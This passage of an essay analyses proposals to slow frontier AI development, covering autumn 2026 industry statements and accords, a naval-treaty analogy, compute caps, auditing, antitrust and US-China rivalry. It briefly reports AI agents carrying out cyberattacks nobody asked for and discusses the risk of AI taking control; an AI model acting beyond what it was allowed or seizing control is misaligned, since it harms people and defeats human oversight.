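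The model leaves out several things that would affect a real agreement. It has only two developers, and a third would presumably make cooperation harder. It also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the developers spend on it. On the other hand, the developers count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

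### The proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The statement described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk by 2026, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

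Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately but didn't promise to slow down alone. A company would behave this way if it believed the risk was in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where pacing is worthwhile only if rivals do it too.

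Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. This is mildly encouraging, since developers are more likely to hold back if each expects the others to. But a chief executive can support a limit that doesn't exist yet without giving anything up. Ordering fewer chips or delaying a model would be much better evidence that a developer is willing to slow down.

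Some critics think the leading companies mainly want to protect themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could protect established firms and their profits.

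Economics supports part of this criticism. A common limit raises rivals' joint profits in the contest model, and the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising seems to have made smokers more loyal to existing brands. But a limit can raise developers' profits and still prevent a disaster. Whom it protects would depend on its details. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would leave room for new ones, while requiring every company to pay for expensive audits would keep many new ones out.

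### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It sets no limit on the speed of AI development and no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

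In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits help only if developers have agreed on a pace and the risk is high enough for the agreement to hold. The accord could therefore provide a way to enforce an agreement on pace that developers haven't made. This would still save time if they made one later, because companies need time to prepare to let auditors into their data centres.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A company that signed and slowed down could still lose customers to Google, one of its closest rivals.

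At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

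The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn to make superhuman AI safe. The value of a short delay depends largely on how long this takes. If it takes ten years, a one-year slowdown would remove only a small part of the danger unless developers used it to arrange a longer one.

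### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have limited an expensive arms race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new battleships that they could hardly afford. Britain owed the United States billions of dollars, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, and Japan's government spent about a third of its budget on its navy in 1921. But none of them wanted to stop while the others kept building.

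In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The resulting treaty, which France and Italy also signed in February 1922, limited the total tonnage of such ships:

| Country | Limit on battleships and battlecruisers |
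|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons |

The treaty also stopped most construction of new battleships for ten years. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 budget year to about $333 million in 1923, and stayed far below the 1921 level for the rest of the decade. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the United States reduced its wartime forces. But governments scrapped battleships they had already ordered, which they would have been unlikely to do without an agreement.

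A shortage of money seems to have helped governments agree to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because each had a plan to build warships that it was glad to abandon if the others abandoned theirs. But the shortage wasn't enough by itself. France was short of money too, yet it refused a low limit on submarines. Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships it would need to hunt submarines. So the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but didn't limit how many cruisers a country could build.

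Navies soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into large aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed within limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree about cruisers. Those two countries and Japan limited their total cruiser tonnage in London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

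Countries turned to cruisers much as the cigarette companies moved from television advertising to discounts, but cruisers were a less complete substitute. They couldn't do everything that battleships did, so a country that built more cruisers didn't force its rivals to spend everything they had saved by building fewer battleships.

### A limit on training compute

A limit on training compute could also push competition elsewhere, and it would weaken as algorithms improved. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model threefold each year. At that rate, a developer training at the limit could do after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start.

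To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit by two thirds each year, which would gradually make it harder to enforce. A model that needed 100,000 chips at first would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four, and many more companies have 1,200 chips than 100,000. Farmers who keep tall weeds out of their dwarf wheat don't have this problem, because new kinds of weed that need a third as much light don't appear every year.

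Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if researchers had less compute to test their ideas, but a limit that applied only to training runs would still let them run smaller experiments.

Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost seven times as large after two years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, developers could then train a model with the equivalent of about 60 times the compute they had when the pause began. They might skip several generations of models that safety researchers could otherwise have studied.

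If an agreement to slow down ended, AI developers with idle chips could start a much larger training run within days. Navies needed years to build large warships after their treaties ended. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. It started building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, but the ship didn't enter service until December 1941, which gave Japan's rivals several years to respond.

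In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that ends a pause can't go faster than it did before. In practice it could, so an agreement to pause would need to end gradually or limit new chips. The risk of a sudden speedup is also a reason to prefer steady pacing to a complete pause, provided developers can keep to the agreed speed.

### A cap on capability research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit that covers more than training runs. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, an independent auditor would check developers' records of how they use their compute, and a cap would limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, the developer moves most of the compute it takes from capability research to its customers:

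| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap also counts compute that serves customers but produces material for training, which brings the total for capabilities to 66 percent before and 20 percent after. Otherwise a developer could describe some of its training work as customer service.

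Customers would get almost 2.7 times as much compute in this example, so the developer could relax its usage limits and earn more. It would lose that advantage if demand fell and the extra chips went unused. Developers therefore lose less under the plan when compute is short, as long as their rivals accept the same cap.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

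The growth of compute helps explain why the delay is so short. If a developer's total compute triples every year, 15 percent of it in about 16 months will be as much as 66 percent is now. Governments could keep lowering the percentage, or limit the number of chips instead of the share.

### How outsiders could check

Auditors would find it easier to count chips than to find out what the chips are doing. They could compare a company's records with its electricity use and its suppliers' sales, and would probably notice a large undeclared data centre. But a company can use the same cluster to serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon just by running different software.

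Even the size of a warship was hard to check without close inspection. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was supposed to weigh no more than 10,000 tons. When it went to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the limit, which Italy had hidden for years. An extra thousand tons or so on one cruiser made little difference to the balance of power, but a secret AI project that found a much better algorithm could matter far more.

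Developers could exploit disagreements about what counts as safety research, since some of it makes models more capable. Auditors would need engineers who could read the code and question the researchers, and some companies would worry about leaks to competitors.

Embedded evaluators could do some of this. They would see unreleased models and how a company trains them, and could report a sudden change much sooner than a yearly audit would. In the more positional version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden progress can end cooperation within about ten weeks, even quarterly reports would be too slow.

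Amodei compares evaluators to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. But American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks still took risks that nearly destroyed them. Evaluators need the authority to act on what they find, or at least to publish it without the company's permission.

### Competition law

Developers that agree with each other to release fewer models might break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they sell. That suspicion is reasonable, since collusion between developers left customers worse off in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

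Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways developers could cooperate, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Joint testing affects what customers can buy much less than an agreed pause does, so it presumably carries less legal risk. But Felstead points out that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage even lawful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. That December, the American competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

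Felstead suggests that Congress could protect safety agreements as it already protects some joint research, and that regulators could publish new guidance. A law that limited every developer directly would avoid much of the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

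The Washington treaty didn't raise this difficulty, because the governments that signed it were the shipyards' customers. They agreed to buy fewer battleships, and the shipyards lost business. AI developers, by contrast, would be agreeing to sell less. A government that approved such an agreement would have to check that it made AI safer, not just more expensive.

The American government seemed reluctant to impose limits in the autumn of 2026. When it announced the White House Accord, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

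### Rivals abroad

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In Gan's model, a developer that slowed down alone achieved only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. A country that slowed down alone could face a similar problem.

The United States may be able to slow down somewhat without falling behind China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the country's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. Compute becomes more useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers.

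If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, all of it held by frontier developers, the American developers could put only 15 percent of theirs into capability research and still use 1.35 units, more than China's total. But if three American companies split that amount equally and kept their work secret from each other, each would have only 0.45 units. Chinese developers that pooled their chips could then use more compute on a single project than any American company. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that China gets around American controls on chip exports.

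Slower American progress would probably slow China down as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. If they could advance at nearly the same speed on their own, an American slowdown could fairly quickly use up a lead of several months.

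Lifland therefore thinks a slowdown lasting many years would need an agreement with China. There has been a little progress towards one. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

An agreement would also have to address the difference in compute. If both countries accepted a 15 percent cap on capability research, the United States would keep its nine-to-one advantage. Japan accepted a similar arrangement in 1922, agreeing to three fifths of the American tonnage. Many of its naval officers resented the ratio from the start, and Japan left the treaty system after Britain and the United States refused to grant it equality. China might accept a smaller share of compute for a few years if it was also worried about losing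 control of AI, but it would have less reason to accept a permanent one.
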